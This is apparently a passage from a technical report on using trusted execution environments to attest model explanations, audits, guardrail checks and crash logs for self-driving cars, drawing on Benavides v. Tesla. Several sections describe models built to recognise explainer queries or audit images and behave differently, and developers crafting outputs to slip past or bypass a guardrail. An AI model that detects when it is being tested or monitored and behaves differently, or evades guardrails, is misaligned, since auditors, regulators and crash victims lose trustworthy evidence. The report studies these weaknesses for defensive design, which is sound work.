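Even a stated reason that passes this test may explain very little. "The crossing is clear" would account for the decision to maintain speed, but it repeats the detection error without explaining it. If a pattern on a bus shelter causes a model to miss the pedestrian, as in the tests by Fernandez and colleagues, the model's stated reason is unlikely to mention the pattern.

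### What an attested explanation would bind

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, propose a signed record for individual inferences, which they call an inference card. The TEE runs the model, hashes the model *M*, the input *I* and the output *O*, and signs the three hashes together. The paper says that explanations would work in the same way, but it does not test any. A complete signature might take the form

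Sign( *h*(*M*) ‖ *h*(*I*) ‖ *h*(*O*) ‖ *h*(*X*) ‖ *s* ‖ *h*(*E*) )

where *h* is a hash function. The parts would prevent different kinds of cheating:

| Part | Meaning | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | The model | Explaining a different, better-behaved model |
| *I* | The camera frame | Explaining a different frame |
| *O* | The output, including the score below the threshold | Explaining a different result |
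| *X* | The explanation program and its settings | Using a modified version of the method |
| *s* | The starting value for the program's random choices | Repeating the run until the result looks good |
| *E* | The explanation | Editing it afterwards |

The value *s* matters because LIME and SHAP choose their altered images partly at random, so two runs can give different explanations. If the carmaker picks *s*, it can produce many properly signed explanations and show the court the most favourable one. The investigator should therefore choose *s* and decide on the method before seeing any results.

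For a model that uses language, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) also hashes the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for the model, and the earlier conversation, because both can change the answer. Its signed evidence includes an attestation from the GPU. If a driving model's reason and planned path are parts of the same signed response, nobody can later combine the path with a reason from another run. The prototype uses server hardware (Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100), so a carmaker would need a comparable GPU in the car or would have to repeat the calculation elsewhere.

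### A model that recognises the explainer

Slack and colleagues showed that the owner of a model can build it so that LIME and SHAP explain it wrongly. Their method combines two classifiers into one:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like real data, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

The owner wants to use a model, *f*, but hide how it works, so they pair it with a harmless substitute, *ψ*. LIME and SHAP query the model with altered inputs, which tend to look different from real ones, and an ordinary classifier can learn to tell them apart. The explainer therefore gets most of its answers from *ψ*, while *f* is used on real people.

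In one test, the researchers used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and a classifier *f* that predicted reoffending from race alone. LIME correctly identified race as the deciding feature of *f*. The combined classifier made exactly the same decisions as *f*, but LIME ranked a meaningless feature that the researchers had added first for every defendant in the test set.

The attack was less effective against SHAP. It removed race from first place for 84 per cent of the defendants, and the combined classifier agreed with *f* on 91 per cent of them. When *ψ* used two meaningless features instead of one, the attack succeeded for only 67 per cent. SHAP's contributions must sum to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features when none stands out.

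A TEE would not detect any of this. The combined classifier is one program with one hash, so even though the explanation would be wrong, the TEE would correctly attest that this model made the decision and that LIME, applied to this model, gave this explanation.

Slack and colleagues tested only tables of data, but a street scene with grey patches over it should be at least as easy to recognise as an altered row in a table. A carmaker that knew its detector often missed dark coats could use this to make the explanations attribute the misses to headlight glare. That would be fraud, which few carmakers may be willing to risk. Patched scenes can also mislead an investigator without any fraud. Nobody trains a detector on them, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its response to a real street.

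Attestation does make this kind of fraud riskier. The hash identifies the model that was in the car, so the carmaker can't remove *ψ* unnoticed after a crash. An expert with access to the model might find the hidden switch, though keeping the model secret would make this harder, as with a backdoor.

The attack dates from 2019, and researchers are still working on defences. *SHLIME* (2025) presents one and uses Slack and colleagues' results for comparison. Such a defence would be useful but would not guarantee faithful explanations, because a model's owner can look for another way to recognise the explainer.

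### Maps that ignore the weights

Gradient maps do not depend on altered images, but some of them fail to show what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues test for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erases everything it has learned, and computing the map again. If the map looks much the same as before, it can't be showing what the network learned. In a related test, they train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the original.

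Plain gradient maps change greatly when the weights are randomized, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which also works backwards through the layers but discards negative values on the way, remain similar even after the whole network has changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists Guided Grad-CAM as another method whose maps do not depend on the weights, and notes that such methods had done well on other measures of quality.

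A map of this kind might clearly trace the pedestrian's outline in the frame at dusk. But if the same method produces that outline for a network with random weights, the map shows only that the image contains a person-shaped edge. An investigator could not then use it to conclude that the detector had registered the person and that the fault must lie in a later step.

Adebayo and colleagues tested networks that classify whole images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that also locate objects, as a pedestrian detector does. A carmaker would have to repeat the tests on its own detector and saliency method.

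A TEE could help here by computing the map twice, once with the real weights and once with random ones, and signing a measure of how similar the two maps are. High similarity would mean that the investigator should ignore the map. Low similarity would show only that the map depends on the weights, not that it describes their effect correctly. The textbook calls this test the bare minimum that any method should satisfy.

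Someone who controls the image can also manipulate the map. Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who altered the maps at will by changing images in ways that people could not see. A signature from the camera would expose such a change if it were made after the camera recorded the frame.

### How long an explanation takes

LIME and SHAP are too slow to explain every frame while the car is driving. The table assumes 1,000 altered images per explanation and uses running times from earlier tests, VECODI's for the microcontroller and those of an object detector under AvaGPU for the driving computer:

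| Computer | One inference | 1,000 inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (Cortex-M33) | 1.16 s | 19 min 22 s |
| Driving computer (Jetson AGX Orin) | 12.3 ms | 12.3 s |

The microcontroller ran a small image classifier, so a pedestrian detector would take even longer. A camera recording 30 frames a second would deliver 369 new frames before the driving computer finished explaining the first one. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 170 metres in that time. Running several altered images at once could shorten the wait, but the computer also needs its GPU for driving.

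Signing adds little time if the TEE signs only the finished explanation. Duddu and colleagues measured 23 to 32 milliseconds per hardware attestation on a server processor. Attesting all 1,000 inferences separately would add 23 to 32 seconds, which is longer than the driving computer takes to run them.

A gradient map takes two passes through the network, so a driving computer could produce one in a fraction of a second. But an accelerator designed only for inference may not support the backward pass, and the calculation needs extra memory for intermediate results. It would usually be more practical to store the frame and compute the map later on a larger computer. The investigator would then need proof that this computer used the same model as the car, which the hash *h*(*M*) provides.

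### Explanations and secrecy

Explanations make it harder to keep a model secret. A single LIME or SHAP explanation takes about 1,000 queries, so a query limit such as VECODI's would have to allow that many, and a thief could use the answers to extract the model. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) notes that the problem is worse for smaller models.

An explanation can also reveal more about a model than its ordinary output does. If a model computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs plus a constant, a thief can copy it with *n* + 1 ordinary queries. With a gradient map, the thief needs only one query, because the map lists all *n* weights and the output that comes with it is enough to work out the constant. One map does not reveal a deep network, because the network's gradient varies from image to image. But each map gives the thief at least one number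 for every pixel, while the detector's normal output for the same frame is a short list of objects.

Gradient maps would also help someone design a misleading sticker, because they contain the pixel-by-pixel information that the Tencent researchers had to work without.

A carmaker could reduce the risk by giving explanations only to investigators, or by publishing only a coarse map with a few large patches. Either way, the carmaker would decide who may examine the model and in how much detail, and after a crash it has an interest in the outcome.

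### Testing the model inside the TEE

A better solution is to run both the secret model and the auditor's tests inside the TEE, and to publish only the signed results. The auditor can then test the model without seeing its weights, and the public doesn't have to trust the carmaker to report the results accurately.

Duddu and colleagues use this approach for what they call property cards, short documents that describe a model or its training data. Companies such as Google and Hugging Face already publish similar documents, but readers have to trust whoever wrote them. In their Laminator system, a program inside an SGX enclave measures the property and signs the result together with hashes of everything it used. The enclave's attestation identifies the program.

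| Subject of the card | What the signature ties together | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data set and, for example, its share of women | 0.36 to 2.05% |
| Training | The data set, the training settings and the finished model | 0.32% at most |
| Accuracy | The model, the test set and the score | 0.35% at most |
| One inference | The model, the input and the output | 40 to 3,955% |

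The percentages for a single inference are so high because the networks were small. One took 0.15 milliseconds to run, and signing its output took 29. Duddu and colleagues therefore suggest attesting a signing key once and using it for every result. The remaining overhead is between 17 and 117 per cent. The paper's table appears to list it as 0.17 to 1.17 per cent, but the measured times show that these figures are fractions. For the image classifiers, most of the overhead came from hashing the model again for each inference. A car could hash the model once, when it loads the weights into protected memory.

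Laminator can also attest fairness, by comparing how often a model gives a certain answer for two groups of people. A carmaker could use the same formula for coats:

| *P*(no detection | dark coat) − *P*(no detection | light coat) |

If every test image contains one pedestrian, this is the difference between the two miss rates. A regulator could require a low value without seeing the detector.

As with proof of execution, the attested program may contain errors. If it counts a detection in the wrong part of the image as a success, the TEE will sign an accuracy figure that is too high. Someone, such as a trusted organisation that certifies the data set, also has to vouch for the test images.

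A test set of driving videos may be too large for protected memory, so the TEE has to read it from an ordinary disk, where malware can change it at any time. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record *d*ᵢ together with its number *i* at the moment the program uses it, and multiply the results:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*)

The multiplication uses a finite number system, so *H* always has the same size. The order of the factors does not matter, so a program can read the records in random order and still get the same *H*. The record numbers reveal whether someone has swapped two records on the disk.

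The method can be slow. The paper's abstract gives an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations, but a job that calculated statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74 per cent longer. The paper reports this overhead as 42.5 per cent, which is the extra time divided by the new total. When the whole collection fitted into protected memory, hashing and attestation added only about four seconds.

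### Attestable audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address the case in which the auditor and the model's owner do not trust each other. The owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the owner cannot train the model on them. An audit works as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image, creates a new pair of keys and attests that the public key belongs to this software.
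2. The owner and the auditor both check the attestation. The owner then encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and test data.
3. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the test program cannot interfere with the rest of the software. The tests produce a single overall result.
4. The TEE signs this result together with hashes of the model, the test program and the test data, and publishes the signed statement in a public log.
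5. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the audited one. It then signs each answer together with the input, the model's hash and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove that the model driving the car at the time had passed its audit.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for its cloud servers, and tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B with 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The enclave could not use a GPU and produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its table gives that figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU.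 The researchers expect an overhead of about five times on a GPU with its own protection.

The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed its weights to four bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU, though other settings also differed. The TEE can attest that it made the compressed model from the full one, and they treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation. A difference of this size could change whether a pedestrian detector passes its audit, so the audit should cover the exact version that the carmaker installs in its cars.

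The audit also depends on the security of the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access, but TEE.fail overcame this protection on Intel and AMD servers. Running the same audit on several makers' TEEs would let verifiers choose which attestation to trust. But it would put the model and the test data at greater risk, because breaking any one of the TEEs would reveal both.

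A model could still fool an audit as Slack and colleagues' classifier did, by detecting the test images and behaving better on them. Detection would be much harder with secret test images from ordinary driving than with LIME's altered images, because ordinary images look like what the camera normally records.

### Proof that a check ran

Audits happen before a model makes its decisions. Some systems instead check every answer with a guardrail, a program that looks for unsafe inputs or outputs. In a car, a guardrail could compare a driving model's stated reason with its planned path and reject the path if they did not match.

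*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that such a check took place. The developer of an AI agent runs it in a TEE, inside a public program that passes all inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs a hash of the public program along with a hash of the question and the answer. Users can then verify that the guardrail ran, while the agent stays private.

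When Jin and colleagues ran tests on Amazon's enclaves, running guardrails and generating answers took 25 to 38 per cent longer than without a TEE, and creating each attestation added about 98 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for a chatbot, but a car has less time to respond. In simulated attacks, they changed the guardrail's code, the attestation and the answer, and verification detected every change.

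Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof of guardrail as proof of safety, even when the proof is valid. The guardrail can make mistakes. One that they tested caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and design answers that get past it. If the public program has a security flaw, the private agent might use it to bypass the guardrail altogether.

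Another limit of the prototype is that it called the guardrail's language model through an outside service, so the attestation covered the request and the reply but not the calculation in between. A driving computer that ran its guardrail on an unprotected GPU would have the same gap.

A proof of guardrail would show that the check ran on the model's decision for the frame at dusk. But if the model had failed to detect the pedestrian, its stated reason ("the crossing is clear") would match its planned path, so the guardrail would not flag the decision.

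### From the average to one frame

Audits and property cards mostly describe how a model performs on average. A regulator can reasonably approve a detector based on 99 per cent accuracy on a certified set of dusk scenes, but an investigator cannot tell from that figure whether the detector was right about the pedestrian in front of the car. The investigator would learn more from a list of the failed test scenes, but publishing it would reveal part of the auditor's secret test and show attackers where the detector is weak.

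Auditors can also use tests inside a TEE to investigate causes. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 dusk scenes with one pedestrian each, and two versions of each scene that differ only in whether the coat is dark or light. The detector misses 40 pedestrians in dark coats and 5 in light ones. It must therefore detect at least 35 of those 40 when their coats are light, so dark coats cause most of its misses in this test. The TEE can sign these numbers without revealing the images or the weights.

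This is stronger evidence than a LIME score or a gradient map, because it comes directly from the detector's behavior on realistic images. But it doesn't show whether the pedestrian in the crash was one of the 35 or one of the other 5, whom the detector might have missed in any coat.

An investigator could find out by repeating the test on the frame from the crash. The TEE would run the car's detector on the original frame and on a copy with a lighter coat, and sign both outputs. If the detector finds the pedestrian only in the copy, the coat probably made the difference. Testing several differently edited copies would help rule out other effects of the editing. The test would take a few runs of the network instead of 1,000, and the carmaker would not have to reveal the weights. But it requires the original frame, which the car may not have stored and the carmaker may not want to hand over.

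## Crash investigations: access to the records of a locked computer

An investigator who wants to test the detector on the frame from a crash first has to obtain the frame. That depends on what the car stored, who can decrypt it and whether the carmaker cooperates. The parties disputed all three in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. The crash data reached Tesla within minutes, but the victims' lawyers got it only five and a half years later, from the car's computer.

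### The crash and the missing snapshot

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph (100 km/h) and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

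After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally gathers its data into a single file, called a snapshot, and uploads it. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video" of what the car detected and planned to do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla indexes each snapshot by the ID of the car's Autopilot computer and the ID of the trip. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla searched for both IDs, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

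The car had uploaded the data about three minutes after the crash, as Electrek (2025) reports from the trial transcripts. A Tesla server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is routine in Teslas, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. A file marked for deletion usually stays in storage until the computer overwrites it, so the copy in the wreck was still recoverable but at risk of being overwritten.

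| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The crash; the snapshot reaches Tesla |
| About June 2019 | A police investigator takes two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tells him the data is corrupted |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs start asking Tesla for the crash data and video |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court it has no further log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
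| October 2024 | A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovers the snapshot |
| April 2025 | The judge orders Tesla to pay the costs of the dispute over the data |
| August 2025 | The jury finds Tesla partly liable |

The service centre visit could have destroyed the evidence. The technician testified that he never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding that the computer had transmitted data that day. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that switching it on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that use the same storage as the snapshot.

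The hacker, known online as greentheonly, objected for this reason when Tesla later proposed powering up the computer. He worked from a forensic copy of its storage instead. Within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, and Electrek agrees with them. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". A manager of Tesla's Autopilot team said at the trial that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he could not explain how or why, according to the legal news service Law360. Judge Beth Bloom had ruled in April 2025 that Tesla had been negligent, but that there was not enough evidence of intent. Her ruling may not settle the question, because it predates the trial testimony, but she had reviewed depositions and arguments from both sides.

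### What the snapshot showed

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning and did not brake. In the video shown to the jury, it detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, while planning a path through the truck.

At 62 mph, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. Even if the car had braked hard as soon as it detected the pedestrian, slowing by about 18 mph every second, it would still have been travelling at about 31 mph at the end of that distance. Earlier detection would have made braking much more effective. The plaintiffs argued that the logs would show the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact.

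Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the video showed that the car failed to warn its driver that the road was ending.

The jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the blame and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that its handling of the data was irrelevant to whether the car was defective and had turned the jury against it. The first point is reasonable, since a failed server search cannot change how engineers designed a car years earlier. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).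 Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

### Security that keeps investigators out

The recovery might fail on a newer car. greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would not be able to extract the data if a similar crash happened today, because Tesla has tightened access to it. The hardware overview by Kühnapfel and colleagues lists unencrypted storage for older Autopilot computers and encrypted storage for newer ones. Encryption appears to have come with Hardware 3 in 2019, so a Model S bought early that year probably still had unencrypted storage.

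The TU Berlin researchers argue in the abstract of their Chaos Computer Club talk that the protections that keep competitors away from Tesla's code and models also keep third parties away from camera recordings that could help crash investigations. In their slides on Hardware 4, they list forensic and privacy investigations among the benefits of breaking into the computer, and warn that time is running out for outside analysis.

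The argument is strongest when the carmaker is also the defendant. Tesla may have searched in good faith, but nobody outside the company could check its conclusion until the plaintiffs had the chip.

However, a voltage attack is a poor way to collect evidence. It requires removing components from the board, and it gives the investigator enough control to alter the data, which the other side can point out in court. If a carmaker left such a weakness in place for investigators, thieves could use it too.

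There are good reasons to lock the computer:

- Privacy. The cameras film the driver's journeys and other people on the street. The 2023 attack recovered fragments of driving video from a board that came from a scrap dealer.
- Theft. Anyone who can read the storage may also be able to copy the software and look for the model weights.
- Tampering. A driver who was speeding has a motive to edit the log before the police see it. If the log is an ordinary unsigned file, an expert may be unable to tell an edited version from the original.

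These reasons justify keeping strangers out of the computer, but not giving the carmaker sole access. Hardware 4 already uses one key for its main storage and another for the network weights. A carmaker could therefore give an investigator the crash records without revealing the weights.

### A record that an investigator can check

A TEE could write a log that neither the owner nor malware in Linux can alter unnoticed. For each camera frame, software in the Secure World would create a short record. The record for the frame at dusk might look like this:

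| Field | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,210 | The position in the log |
| Time | 17:42:07.433 | When the frame arrived, by the car's clock |
| Frame hash | 9f3a… | Which image the detector received |
| Program and model hash | c07e… | Which software and weights processed it |
| Output | No objects; highest pedestrian score 0.20, threshold 0.50 | What the detector reported |
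| Planner's decision | Maintain 50 km/h | What the car did with the output |
| Previous hash | 51bd… | The link to record 48,209 |

Thirty records a second, at about 200 bytes each, would fill roughly 22 megabytes an hour. But if a compressed frame takes one megabyte, an hour of video from one camera takes 108 gigabytes. The car could keep only the last 30 seconds of video, about 900 megabytes, and stop overwriting it when the crash sensors trigger. The frame hash would later prove that a stored image matches the record.

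The last field creates a hash chain. If *r*ᵢ is the content of record *i* and *H* is a hash function, the hash of each record is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose someone edits record 48,210 to show that the detector did find a pedestrian. The record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 48,211. The forger can correct that copy, but the correction changes the hash of record 48,211, and so on up to the newest record.

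A forger can recalculate all those hashes in moments, so the chain also needs a signature. The Secure World signs the newest hash with a key that Linux cannot use. That one signature covers every earlier record, because changing any of them would change the newest hash. Signing the chain also takes less time than signing each record. VECODI's microcontroller is too slow to sign 30 records a second, but it could sign the chain once a second.

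Someone could still delete the newest records and keep an older signature, which leaves a shorter log that looks complete. To make this detectable, the car could regularly send the newest hash to another computer, such as the gateway or an outside service. If it does this once a second, a forger can remove at most the last second of records unnoticed. Since that second may be the most important, the car should also send the newest hash as soon as its sensors detect a crash.

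An outside copy of a hash would also have helped in *Benavides*. Tesla's server could have signed a receipt containing the snapshot's hash, and the car could have sent a copy to an independent archive. The plaintiffs could then have used that copy in 2023 to show that Tesla had received the snapshot, even though Tesla could not find it in its index. The archive would have held only the hash, so its operator would have learned nothing about the journey.

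### Who holds the key

The car should encrypt the stored frames and logs, but it does not have to give the whole key to one party. Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, can split a key *k* among the manufacturer, the owner and an independent authority so that any two of them can recover it. The car picks a random number *a* and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax*

The manufacturer receives *f*(1), the owner *f*(2) and the authority *f*(3). These values give three points on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at *k*. It takes two of the points to determine the line, and therefore *k*. For example, if *k* = 7 and *a* = 5, the shares are 12, 17 and 22, and the manufacturer and the owner can calculate *k* as 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. Real systems use much larger numbers and a finite number system, in which a single share reveals nothing about *k*.

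With this arrangement, the authority and the owner could open the records even if the manufacturer refused or had lost its share. Neither the manufacturer alone nor a thief who stole one share could look through a customer's journeys. But two parties together could also open the records without good reason, so the law would have to define when they may.

### What a signed log cannot repair

A TEE can protect only what the software records. About 1.65 seconds before the crash in Key Largo, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert, but the car recorded no reason. A signature would have proved that nobody had removed a reason from the record, but the record still wouldn't have shown why Autopilot switched off.

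The TEE would also sign a record with the wrong time. The record numbers preserve the order of events within one computer, but an investigator has to compare its log with those of other units. If the driving computer's clock is one second ahead of the brake ECU's, matching their logs by time misplaces a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour by 14 metres. The computers could reduce this problem by regularly recording each other's newest record number.

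A signed log is also useless to outsiders if only the manufacturer can decrypt it. The manufacturer can then decide which records to release, or say that it cannot find them. The hash chain would show that records are missing, but investigators could not recover them from it.

An attacker who extracts the signing key with a voltage fault can write a new log with a valid chain. Hashes stored outside the car before the attack would still expose changes to older records.

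### What the law requires cars to record

Most existing rules cover two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder (EDR) stores what the car did in the seconds around a crash, including its speed and braking. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) mainly records whether the driver or the system was in control.

In the United States, the federal regulation 49 CFR Part 563 sets standards for EDRs in cars that have them. A December 2024 amendment raises the required recording time before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds, and the recording rate from two to ten measurements a second. As published, it gave most carmakers until September 2027 to comply. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or lessee. The act was written for EDRs, so it does not clearly give an owner the right to an Autopilot snapshot.

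UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) in cars with an automated lane keeping system, which steers and brakes without the driver having to watch the road. The DSSAD must record when the lane keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a timestamp, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version. The regulation also requires protection against manipulation and a standard interface for reading the data.

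These rules do not require the car to keep the camera frame or the detector's output. In the crash at dusk, an EDR would show that the car was travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and did not brake. A DSSAD would add that the automated system was in control and which software it had. Neither would show whether the detector had missed the pedestrian or the planner had failed to respond to a correct detection. If the car had only a driver-assistance system like McGee's, Regulation 157 would not apply.

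China has its own mandatory standard for recorders in cars with automated driving systems, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, still in draft at the start of 2026, would require manufacturers to monitor their systems on the road and report safety problems. Such reports can show a pattern across many cars, but an investigator of a single crash still needs that car's records.

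### Reconstructing what happened and explaining why

Even a complete record may not explain a decision. After the snapshot was recovered, both sides in *Benavides* agreed that the car had detected the pedestrian and not braked. They still disagreed about whether McGee had disabled automatic emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla also argued that it had designed the braking function to respond only to objects in the car's lane. The plaintiffs' expert never firmly concluded that the function should have activated.

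Investigators could have answered some of these questions with a more detailed log. The braking function could record whether it was active, whether it classified an object as being in the car's path, and which condition stopped it from braking. This works for ordinary program code because engineers wrote the conditions it tests and can name them. A neural network has no such list of conditions, and a generated explanation may not describe how the network produced its output.

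Replaying the input can help with both. In a replay, an investigator runs the same software and weights on the stored frame, ideally inside a TEE to keep the network secret. For the frame at dusk, there are two main outcomes:

- The replay also returns an empty list. The detector's error is then reproducible, and the investigator can go on to the test with a lighter coat.
- The replay finds the pedestrian. Something other than the frame and the weights must then have affected the original run, such as a flipped bit in memory, malware or a difference in the test set-up.

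For a crash like McGee's, the investigator could replay the whole braking program twice, once with the recorded accelerator pedal position and once with the pedal released. If the program brakes only in the second run, pressing the accelerator prevented it from braking.

Many driving systems combine several frames to track objects, so for a fair replay the investigator needs the earlier frames or the program's stored state as well as the current image. The carmaker must also have kept the old weights, because an update may have replaced them in the car and they cannot be recreated from the hash in the log, which only identifies the right version.

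A different accelerator can also change the result slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation matters. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Accelerators may add the same numbers in different orders, creating small differences that can pass through many layers. These differences are unlikely to raise a pedestrian score from 0.20 to the threshold of 0.50, but they could raise a score of 0.4999 to it. The investigator should therefore use the same type of chip and compare the scores as well as the final lists.

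Replay also becomes less reliable once the car's behaviour changes. If the corrected detector makes the car brake at the first frame, the car's later position and camera view would differ from the recording. To find out whether the car would have stopped in time, the investigator has to simulate the rest of the drive, and the result depends on assumptions about the brakes, the road surface and the pedestrian's movements.
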